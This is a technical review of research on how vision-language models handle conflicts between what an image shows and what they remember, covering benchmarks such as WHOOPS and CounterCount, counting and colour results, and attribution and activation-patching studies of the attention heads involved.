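A model that calls a blue strawberry red may have failed to detect the blue. Or it may have detected the blue but answered from memory anyway, an error that Vankadaru and DuTell call prior override. The output is the same either way, so a valid test must check both the model's prior, without the image, and its perception.

Vankadaru and DuTell check a model's prior by withholding the image. They use WHOOPS, a set of generated images that defy common sense, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. They count an item as a conflict for a model only if the model favors the expected answer from the text alone, since otherwise the image has no prior to contradict. Between 391 and 425 of the 500 items met this criterion, depending on the model.

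This check works only if the text names the subject, because a question like "How many legs does this animal have?" can't be answered without the image. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead tested five models on unaltered images first, and all five identified every subject and counted its parts correctly. This confirms that the models can normally answer such questions, but it doesn't show whether they relied on memory or the image, since both give the same answer for an ordinary dog.

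Perception is harder to check. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) showed three VLMs pictures of animals with an extra leg, and the models gave the wrong leg count for almost all of them. They then trained a small network and an image generator to redraw each picture using only the vectors at the visual tokens after each model's last layer. The training images were all ordinary photographs, so nothing in the training would have taught the generator to add legs. People viewing the redrawn animals counted the altered number of legs in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E2B.

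Li and colleagues conclude that the models see the evidence but fail to use it. Their result rules out one kind of misperception, in which the encoder discards the extra leg. Information that survives to the last layer must also have been present in earlier layers, where the answer could still draw on it. But the information can be present without the legs having been counted, as it is in a photograph of a five-legged dog. A model could retain enough detail to redraw every leg and still be unable to count them, and the reconstruction can't distinguish that from memory overriding the image. The probes that Zhou and colleagues trained on ostrich images are a closer test because they predict the count directly. They favoured the true count in only about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar one.

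Attention gives mixed evidence. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that deeper layers reliably attend to the relevant region, often even when the model answers wrongly. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) found that two models attended more to the parts they had to count when they answered correctly, by 35.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% in Gemma-3-4B. Some wrong counts may therefore come from attending too weakly to the image, a failure somewhere between misperception and override.

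A stricter approach is to keep only images on which the model passes both checks. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) starts with 469 recoloured objects and keeps those for which the model can give both the colour in the image and the usual colour, depending on which the prompt requests. This guarantees a real conflict between image and memory, but it also removes every case in which the model wrongly gives the usual colour, such as calling a recoloured strawberry red. The remaining images therefore can't show how often memory overrides the image.

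### KOALA's results

Carragher and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3-vision, Qwen2-VL-7B and GPT-4o-mini, all released in 2023 or 2024, on photographs in which software had altered or erased the object in question.

| Conflict | Measure | Result before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recoloured or reshaped object | Answers that gave the original label | About 20% |
| Missing object | Answers that acknowledged the problem | Under 30% for the best model |
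| Two images that disagree | Answers that acknowledged the problem | Under 1% |

They conclude from the 20% that VLMs are largely robust to conflicts between image and memory. They didn't check whether the models had memorised the original answers, so this may overstate the models' robustness. One question is about the colour of the horse that a particular athlete rode at the 2008 Olympics. A small model may have no memorised colour for that horse, in which case there is no conflict. The figure could also understate robustness. Human raters rejected 24% of the new labels for these edits, and if an edit left the colour unchanged, the original label would still be right.

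Carragher and colleagues counted an answer as acknowledging a missing object only if it contained a phrase such as "cannot", "not visible" or "not enough". "He is holding nothing" contains none of the listed phrases, so it would count as an error. The models may therefore have noticed missing objects somewhat more often than reported.

When two images disagreed, the models usually gave one of the two candidate answers, choosing each about equally often. A model can make this error without misperceiving anything or relying on memory, because if it looks at only one photograph of the room, it will name the ceiling colour shown there. It has to compare the photographs to discover that they disagree.

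The scene may affect whether a model reports an object that has been erased from an image. Carragher and colleagues removed a baseball bat from two photographs and asked ChatGPT "what is he holding?" about each. For a child in a field, the answer was "There doesn't appear to be an object clearly visible in his hands." For a player in a stadium, the answer described a batsman "holding a baseball bat as he prepares to swing". The photographs also differ in clothing, pose and hand position, so this pair can't show that the stadium caused the second answer. Pasting the same player, without the bat, into a field and a stadium would test that.

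Carragher and colleagues looked for the same effect across the dataset. GPT-4o-mini rated each image from 1 to 10 for how likely a viewer would be to ask the question, and accuracy on missing objects fell as the rating rose. But the rating measures how naturally the question fits the image, which is only loosely related to how strongly the scene suggests a bat.

Fine-tuning on KOALA's examples helped with missing objects on all three datasets and raised accuracy on most of the original questions by 5% to 10%. For altered objects, it reduced how often Phi-3 gave the original label by only 4% and had no effect on the other two models. When given pairs of images, the fine-tuned models recognised more conflicts but also declined to answer most ordinary questions about two images that agreed. They may have learned to decline whenever they receive two images, without comparing them.

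### Colour and size

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built the Visual CounterFact dataset from objects with a well-known colour or size. They used masks from SAM 2 to change an object's hue while keeping its texture and shading, or to resize two objects so that, for example, a fly is larger than a strawberry. The dataset has 575 images with altered colours and 877 with altered sizes. Each model answered two questions about each image, one about the object shown (for example, "this" strawberry) and one about such objects in general ("most" strawberries). The table gives the share of correct answers.

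| Model and attribute | "This", altered image | "This", ordinary image | "Most", altered image | "Most", ordinary image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, colour | 81.7% | 82.1% | 37.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, colour | 83.7% | 85.2% | 47.5% | 87.1% |
| Janus-Pro-7B, colour | 82.6% | 86.8% | 43.3% | 84.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, size | 82.2% | 89.9% | 32.2% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, size | 94.0% | 98.2% | 23.2% | 96.6% |

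Recolouring an object lowered accuracy on "this" questions by at most 4.2 percentage points. In most of the remaining errors, the models confused similar hues, such as gold and orange, so they rarely called a blue strawberry red. It was more common for them to make the reverse error. They often gave the colour in the altered image when asked what colour most strawberries are.

The ordinary image shows the usual colour, so the models could have got the high scores in the last column by reading the colour from the picture rather than recalling it. Asking the "most" question without an image would have been a better test of the prior.

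### Counts

Counting gives nearly the opposite result. Vo and colleagues tested five leading models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) on animals with an extra leg, logos with an extra stripe, and altered flags and game boards. Average accuracy was 17.05% on their counting questions and 1.01% on birds with three legs. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the surroundings contributed to the errors.

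CounterCount has 554 pairs of images. Each pair contains an image of a familiar subject, such as a rabbit, and an edited copy with an unusual number of some part, such as four ears. Most counts are small to keep the task easy for people. Sixteen VLMs chose among four answers, one of which was the familiar count.

| | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 VLMs | 91.6% | 49.5% |
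| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The models gave the familiar count in 77% of their errors on altered images. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that weak counting would have spread the errors over many numbers. This assumes that a model that can't count picks numbers at random, but it could instead fall back on memorized facts about rabbits. Counting ability did matter, since accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall in this way, presumably because the models could answer from memory.

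Several interventions helped a little. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points, as did a warning that the images might be unrealistic. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points on average. Strengthening attention to the counted parts added 3.3 points, although Alzahrani and colleagues chose the best of twelve settings for each model. The small gain from blurring suggests that recognising the rabbit is not the whole problem, but the models may still have recognised it from its row of long ears.

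*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of evidence with PriVE-Bench. Its 1,469 altered images include objects with missing parts, unusual counts, changed logos, familiar products in the wrong colours, and brain scans in which the tumour region comes from a different type of MRI. Each answer counts as correct, biased (the answer the prior supports) or other. The original images test whether the model can answer the question at all. The last two columns give the change in accuracy when the model also sees the original image, and when it gets a crop or an enlargement of the relevant region (whichever worked better).

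| Model | Correct, original | Correct, altered | Biased, altered | With both images | With crop or zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | +7.8 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | +0.7 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | +9.5 | −2.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | 59.7% | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | +11.4 | −0.7 |

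Counting was again the worst category, with an average of 77.9% biased answers across the eight models tested. Enlarging the relevant region lowered counting accuracy by 3.1 points, so poor resolution probably wasn't the main obstacle. The gains for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that some of their other errors came from poorly resolved detail.

These error rates are higher than ordinary use would produce because Sun and colleagues deliberately mentioned the familiar fact in the prompt before asking the question, which strengthened the prior. Vo and colleagues used neutral wording, so the wording can't explain the models' low scores in their study.

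### Telling the model which source to use

Li and colleagues tested whether models can switch between image and memory on request. Their benchmark, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 examples about colour, size, count, weight, and place or time. One shows the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. The model answers each question twice, once when told to consider only the image and once when told to ignore it. The Eiffel Tower example counts as correct only if the model ranks "desert" above "cityscape" under the first instruction and below it under the second.

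On average, six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families were right 45.7% of the time when told to use the image and 68.9% when told to ignore it, but they were right under both instructions in only 14.7% of examples. A model that prefers the same answer under both instructions gets exactly one of them right, so its two accuracies add up to 100%. Here they add up to 114.6%, and the excess closely matches the share of examples with both right. So in about 85% of examples, the instruction didn't change which answer the model preferred.

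The models relied more on the image for colour and size, and more on memory for count, weight, and place or time. This agrees with the results of Visual CounterFact and CounterCount, and here the same models showed both patterns under the same procedure.

Li and colleagues also replaced each image with a sentence that said the same thing, such as "The Eiffel Tower is surrounded by desert." When told to follow the evidence, the models followed the sentence 73.9% of the time and the image 45.7% of the time. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since the sentence gives the answer while the model has to work it out from the image. When told to ignore the evidence, the models did equally well with sentences and images.

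Fine-tuning on the examples about place and time raised the share with both answers right from 14.7% to 52.7% across all five attributes. Colour improved greatly, although the training included no colour examples. Weight barely improved, and results for counting remained much lower than for colour.

### Scores of newer models

Recent scores are highest on WHOOPS, whose images usually show an unexpected object in place of the expected one. Scores on CounterCount are much lower, even for models released in 2026.

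| Model | Conflict | Answers that followed the image | Date of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unexpected object | 95.1% | November 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Unexpected object | 92.0% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Unexpected object | 90.1% | November 2026 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Unusual count | 64.6% | 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Unusual count | 62.1% | 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Unusual count | 47.5% | 2026 |

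GPT-5.6 Luna was also tested on CounterCount and scored below the best open models. Vankadaru and DuTell, who ran the WHOOPS tests, left out the 10% to 12% of replies that matched neither the expected answer nor the one in the image, which makes their percentages look somewhat better. They also allowed GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 a little reasoning, while Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off. Reasoning helped little on CounterCount, so most of the gap between the two tests probably comes from the difference in the kind of evidence.

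### Why colour and counts differ

A change in colour is easier for a model to detect than a change in number. Recolouring a strawberry alters every visual token over it, and any one of them is enough to answer the question. An extra leg alters only a few tokens, and the model also has to distinguish and count the legs. Li and colleagues similarly separate attributes that are directly visible from those that require reasoning, such as weight, which a model must infer from an image of a pencil outweighing a basketball on a balance. But they place size in the reasoning group, and the models' answers about size followed the image, so the need for reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

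The strength of the prior matters too. Vankadaru and DuTell measured its effect together with the clarity of the image. If P is the probability that the image's answer wins, their model is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = *a* ln τ − *b*π + *c*

Here τ is the clarity of the image, equal to 1 for a clean image and 1/(1 + σ²) for a blur of radius σ. The strength of the prior, π, is how much the model favors the expected answer without the image, compared with the average item. For LLaVA-1.5, *a* is 0.31 and *b* is 0.22. With *c* set to 1 for illustration, the model's answer matches the image 73% of the time for a clean image and an average prior. This falls to 43% with a blur of radius 8, 64% with a prior stronger by 2 logits, and 32% with both.

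Both effects appeared in nearly all of the eleven open models, but together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases. When the image was already clear, sharpening the unexpected object or raising its contrast did not make any of the nine models tested follow the image over memory more often.

Models may have stronger priors about counts than about colours, since almost every dog has four legs while many objects come in several colours. CounterCount offers some support for this, as models gave the familiar count for 73% of altered insects but only 9% of altered houses, and houses vary much more in their parts than insects do. But insect legs are also thinner and more numerous than house doors, so difficulty of counting could explain some of the difference.

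Wording changes the result by strengthening one answer or by changing what the question asks. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* treats the phrasing of a question and memorised knowledge as two parts of the same textual prior. In one example from *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), the model has to complete a caption for an image of a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman is holding up to her. Rewording the caption without changing its meaning lowered the prior probability of "nose" from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model's answer for the same image changed from "nose" to "face". The paper's examples were chosen to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how common it is.

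For animals, the image itself seems to trigger the prior once the model recognises the subject. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in their questions and saw almost no change in accuracy or bias. For logos, however, Vo and colleagues found that adding a brand name to an image of an altered logo lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points.

Faulty images may also cause low counting scores. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Gemini to make altered images, and 88.9% of the colour images passed inspection but only 36.4% of the counting images did. An image generator may have trouble drawing a five-legged dog for much the same reason that a VLM has trouble counting its legs. In CounterCount, people scored 97.5% on the altered images, so faulty images can't explain the models' results there.

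When an object is missing from the image, a model must notice the absence and also respond correctly, which often means declining to answer or rejecting the question's assumption. A question about a blue strawberry, by contrast, has an ordinary one-word answer. Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that existing benchmarks tend to overlook whether models decline when retrieved documents don't contain the answer. A model that has learned always to produce an answer will fail tests with missing objects even if it notices that the bat is gone.

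But models also struggle with absence when they don't have to decline to answer. In CounterCount the answer is always a number, and the models gave the familiar count in 64% to 67% of cases when an edit had removed a part, compared with 22% to 36% when it had added one. Models also make many errors on MissingBench-Verified, which only asks whether a part is visible. An extra ear on a rabbit gives the model something to detect, but a missing ear leaves only background, and the rest of the rabbit still supports the usual answer.

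## Locating the evidence behind a conflict answer

Knowledge conflicts are useful for testing attribution maps because the rival answers come from different sources. If a picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, the answer "sun" has to come from the picture, while "moon" probably comes from the model's knowledge. *VTK-Bench* (2026) uses this principle to assign each preset answer to the image, the text or the model's knowledge. The researcher also knows which object contradicts the usual answer, so a segmenter can mask it before anyone computes the attribution map. The batter's photograph is harder to interpret because the bat and the stadium support the same answer.

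### What the map should show

When a model answers "sun", a faithful map should highlight the sun. It is less clear what the map should highlight when the model answers "moon". The words "The wolf is howling at the" may be enough to produce that answer, in which case no part of the picture supports it. Or the model may have detected the sun but still produced the memorized answer, or misidentified the sun as a moon. The table gives invented values for the logit of "moon" minus the logit of "sun".

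| How the model treats the sun | Gap with the whole picture | Gap with the sun hidden | Effect of the sun on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks it | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sees it, but memory outweighs it | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Mistakes it for the moon | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The answer is "moon" in all three rows, but the sun has no effect in the first, counts against the answer in the second and supports it in the third. Only a map with positive and negative values can distinguish all three cases. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so it would leave the sun dark in the first two rows. A map that shows only the size of each gradient could make the sun bright in the last two.

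The logit of "moon" alone can also mislead. Suppose that the sun in the second row raises the logit of "moon" by 1, because it is a bright disc in the sky, and the logit of "sun" by 4. A map of the "moon" logit would show the sun as support for "moon", although it pushes the model towards "sun". The sun's effect on the difference between the logits, "moon" minus "sun", is −3, which correctly marks it as evidence against "moon".

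Yin and Neubig (2022) made the same argument for text models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient maps usually highlight the word just before the answer, here "from", which explains the "-ing" but not the choice of verb. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model wrote "barking" instead of "crying", the map highlighted "dog". For "barking" instead of "walking", it highlighted "stop".

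This kind of map requires a suitable rival answer. A conflict dataset supplies one in advance, but otherwise one can be hard to find. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of words in text models' failures on four benchmarks. They accepted a pair only if replacing the wrong word corrected the model's response, and found one for 17% to 41% of failures. The maps were informative in some of these cases but not all.

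### The WHOOPS-AHA! study

Ortu and colleagues built WHOOPS-AHA! from the 500 strange images in WHOOPS. For each image, GPT-4o wrote a sentence that stops just before the decisive word, such as "The wolf is howling at the". It also listed single words that fit common knowledge, such as "moon" and "night", and others that fit the image, such as "sun" and "daylight". The memory answer is the common-knowledge word to which the model being tested assigns the highest probability given the text alone. The image answer is the image-based word to which it assigns the highest probability given both the text and the image.

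The dataset excludes examples in which a word matching the image already scored higher than the memory answer without the image, leaving 436 examples for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 432 for Gemma3-12B. In one example, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% from the text alone. With the image, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" reached 26%. Across the dataset, the memory answer still had the higher logit with the image in 27% of examples for LLaVA-NeXT and 24% for Gemma3, so the models usually followed the image.

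Ortu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads behind each answer. They used the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix as if the vector came from the last layer. They applied it to each head's contribution at the final position to see whether the head favoured "sun" or "moon". In each model, they selected the 20 heads that most strongly favoured the image answer and the 20 that most strongly favoured the memory answer. These 40 heads are about 4% of the 1,024 in LLaVA-NeXT, and most are in the last layers. The image-favouring heads placed 61% of their attention on visual tokens, compared with 29% for the memory-favouring heads and 22% for the average head.

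The logit lens is only approximate, because later layers can change what a head has written. To test whether the heads affect the answer, Ortu and colleagues altered their attention at the final position:

- They multiplied the attention of the image-favouring heads to visual tokens by 1 − λ.
- They multiplied the attention of the memory-favouring heads to text tokens by 1 + λ.

A positive λ favours memory and a negative λ favours the image. With λ between −3 and 3, the share of memory-based answers ranged from 16% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and reached 83% in Gemma3. The same change to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect, so the result depends on which heads are altered.

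The range from 16% to 74% probably overstates how much these heads affect the answer in normal use. At λ = 3, the first factor is −2 and the second is 4. The negative factor makes the image-favouring heads subtract evidence they would normally add. In LLaVA-NeXT, this setting also lowered the memory answer's average rank among all possible next words from 3rd to 31st. An answer counts as memory-based in this test if "moon" has a higher logit than "sun", even though the model might have written neither word.

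### Whether the heads are specific to conflicts

Ortu and colleagues tested whether the image-favouring heads handle all visual information. They set these heads' attention to the image to zero and asked the models 1,000 yes-or-no questions from POPE about whether an object was present. Accuracy stayed at 84% for Gemma3 and 87% for LLaVA-NeXT, but fell to 50% for both models without the image.

Ortu and colleagues conclude that the models use these heads specifically to resolve conflicts. The control shows that the models don't need the heads to answer whether an object is present, but it doesn't show that the heads are unused on ordinary images. Ortu and colleagues selected the heads for writing words such as "sun", and a POPE question needs only "yes" or "no". Other heads may also have taken over. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup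 heads in text models that start doing a task when the usual heads are disabled. A closer control would have the models complete the same kind of sentence for ordinary pictures, such as a wolf howling at the moon.

The heads appear to generalise to other conflicts. When Ortu and colleagues repeated the selection on the recoloured objects in Visual CounterFact, 13 of the 20 image-favouring heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 of the 20 in Gemma3 were the same as before. Two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one head on average.

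### Removing what the heads attend to

If the image-favouring heads get the evidence for "sun" from particular patches of the image, removing those patches should make the model answer "moon". Ortu and colleagues ranked the patches by how much attention these heads gave them, then set the visual tokens for the highest-ranked patches to zero. In LLaVA-NeXT, removing 10% to 30% of the patches sharply increased the share of memory-based answers, which levelled off at around 80%. Removing patches chosen by gradient had a smaller effect, and removing the same number of random patches had very little.

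Any loss of image information could favour the memory answer, so removing random patches is an essential control. Removing them has little effect, which shows that the location of the removed patches matters. A comparison with an object's mask couldn't show this.

About a fifth of the answers still matched the image after the effect levelled off. The researchers kept only examples where the model favours the memory answer without the image, so the remaining tokens probably still held some information about the contradicting object.

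### Comparing the heads with an object mask

Ortu and colleagues compared attribution maps for LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma3 with SAM 3 masks of the contradicting object in 20 images. The table gives the median attribution ratio, with the range of the middle half of the results in brackets. A ratio above 1 means that the map is weighted towards the object.

| Model | Image-favouring heads | Gradients | Random heads |
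|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 4.41 (1.09–7.85) | 1.74 (1.09–2.01) | 0.92 (0.71–1.22) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 2.05 (1.48–3.33) | 1.88 (1.26–2.44) | 1.09 (0.86–1.25) |

In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads outperformed the gradients by only 0.17, far less than in Gemma3, where their results also varied more. Both differences were statistically significant, but 20 images are too few to establish the size of the advantage, especially in Gemma3.

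The comparison also favours the heads because Ortu and colleagues chose them from hundreds of candidates for promoting the image answer over the memory answer. The gradient involved no such selection and was computed from the image answer's logit alone, so it contained no information about the memory answer. To use the heads as an attribution method on a new model, a researcher would first need a few hundred conflict examples to identify the heads.

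We can conclude little about Grad-CAM from this result, because the baseline measures only the size of the gradient at each visual token, not its sign. A Grad-CAM map could be better or worse. A fairer comparison would use signed gradients of the difference between the two answers' logits, along with Grad-CAM maps for the same difference.

Splitting the ratios by the model's answer would also help. Gemma3 gave the memory answer a higher logit in about a quarter of the dataset. If its heads highlight the sun only when the model answers "sun", their attention is evidence about the source of the answer. If they highlight the sun just as much when the model answers "moon", they locate the contradicting object but don't explain the answer.

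### Copying internal values between runs

Activation patching runs a model on two inputs and copies chosen internal values from the first run into the second. If the second run's output moves towards the first run's answer, the copied values carried information that affects the choice between the two answers. V-SEAM uses this technique on edited images, and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* applies it to single attention heads in five models from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families.

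The two runs use the same picture of a blue strawberry but different questions, one about its colour "here" and one about the colour a strawberry "usually" has. Keeping only the images on which a model answers both questions correctly leaves between 73 and 212 per model. It measures the effect of copying a head's output by how far the difference between the two logits moves:

restoration = (difference after copying − original difference) / (difference in the other run − original difference)

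Suppose "red" leads by 3 in the "usually" run and trails by 5 in the "here" run. If copying one head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run reduces the lead to 1, the restoration is (1 − 3) / (−5 − 3) = 0.25, so the head accounts for a quarter of the difference between the runs.

Only 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads had a clear effect. The researchers then zeroed the final-position outputs of the heads that promoted the switch between answers. Between 68% and 96% of memory-based answers changed to the colour in the picture, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of image-based answers changed to the usual colour. The paper concludes that VLMs follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory.

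These heads can be redundant, as objects in a photograph can. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing 21 heads together changed many answers that stayed the same when any one of them was removed. In PaliGemma 3B, however, removing a single head changed 59% of memory-based answers.

The heads selected by contrasting the two questions may carry the instruction in the word "usually" rather than settle a conflict between image and memory. To test this, the researchers selected heads a second time by keeping the question fixed and changing the strawberry's colour. In three of the five models, removing this second set changed more image-based answers than memory-based ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, it changed 40.6% of image-based answers and 1.4% of memory-based ones. The researchers emphasise that 40.6% is still well below 68%, but the result also means that the asymmetry depends on how the heads are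 chosen. The asymmetry may also not apply to mistakes, because "red" was the correct answer to the "usually" question.

The study also found that the amount of attention a model gives the image doesn't always show whether its answer came from the image or from memory. In the Qwen and LLaVA-NeXT models, the selected heads gave more attention to the image when the model answered "blue" than when it answered "red". In PaliGemma, their total attention to the image was almost the same for both answers, but the information they read was different.

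### When the wrong answer comes from memory

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied the more familiar error, in which a model shown a blue banana answers "yellow" when asked its colour. In ten VLMs, small classifiers could read the colour in the image from the model's internal vectors about equally well whether or not the model answered correctly. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the colour but fail to use it. This supports the second row of the table of explanations for "moon", in which the model detects the sun but memory outweighs it.

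They also copied values from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one, at one layer chosen for each model. The table gives the range across nine models.

| Positions copied | Answers that changed from the image's colour to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| All | 60–84% |
| Visual tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Final position only | 0–1% |

The first row reveals little about the chosen layer, because copying the values at every position from the yellow banana run makes all later layers repeat that run, whichever layer is chosen. The other rows are more informative. Copying only the visual tokens had nearly the same effect in most models, so at that layer the evidence about the colour was still mainly in those tokens.

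Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that copying only the final position fails for VLMs because visual information is spread over many tokens. The choice of layer probably explains the failure better. After the last layer, the vector at the final position alone determines the answer, so copying it there would always transfer the answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* copied the final position at every layer and found large effects in the later layers. The two results are consistent if information about the colour starts in the visual tokens and reaches the final position in later layers.

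None of these rows shows which part of the picture the colour evidence came from, because each treats the visual tokens as one block. One test would be to copy only the tokens inside the banana's mask and compare the result with copying an equal number of background tokens.

### Correct location, wrong answer

A map can highlight the right part of an image even when the model's answer is wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* found this for attention in the deeper layers, using VisualCOT, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer. In one example, a model attended to the right region but connected the brand name "logitech" with a "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training text.

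Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) found similar cases with *SPD-Faith Bench*, which has 3,000 pairs of nearly identical photographs. GPT-4o planned the edits, LaMa did the inpainting, and people checked the results. Each edit recolours, removes or moves an object, and each pair has one to five differences. The model has to describe what changed between the photographs, so common knowledge about the scene helps little.

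Lv and colleagues compared attention maps and token activation maps with the models' written descriptions, and distinguished two kinds of failure. In perceptual blindness, attention misses the region that changed and the description is a guess. In perception-reasoning dissociation, attention falls on the correct region but the text describes the change wrongly. They interpret the second kind as a plausible story overriding the visual evidence.

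The maps don't fully support that interpretation. Attention shows which positions a head reads from, but not whether the information it gets there is correct, so a model may attend to the right car and still misread its new colour. Lv and colleagues also give examples of the two failures but don't count them, so it is unclear how common each is.

Lv and colleagues' benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of dissociation. GLM-4.5V, the best of the 12 models at detecting that the photographs differed, did so in 92.5% of cases but scored 58.3% for faithful reasoning. They attribute the gap to reasoning that isn't fully based on the images. But detecting that two photographs differ is easier than describing up to five changes, and a model could also lose points by missing some of them.

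They also asked each model separately whether the two photographs were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, which fits their view that models guess when uncertain. Qwen2.5-VL-7B contradicted itself less often on the hard pairs (12.2%) than on the easy ones (23.0%). A model that completely misses a small change can consistently answer that the photographs are the same, so a low rate of contradiction doesn't mean it detected the evidence.

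Lv and colleagues also use the maps to adjust the model's output. Their method, SAGE, hides the image regions where the attention map and the token activation map are both bright. If a word's logit falls when those regions are hidden, SAGE adds half of that fall to the word's original logit. Together with two changes to the model's internal processing, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score for faithful reasoning from 29.5 to 33.7, but the combined result doesn't show how much the maps contributed. Adjusting the logits can also strengthen a mistake. If a model misreads a green car as blue, hiding the car may lower the logit of "blue", and SAGE would then make "blue" more likely.

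When a model calls a green car blue, comparing the logits of "green" and "blue" before and after hiding the car could show what caused the error. If hiding the car makes "blue" less likely relative to "green", the car's region supported the mistake, as when a model mistakes the sun for a moon. If "blue" becomes more likely relative to "green", the region supported the right answer but something else outweighed it. An attention map could be equally bright over the car in both cases.
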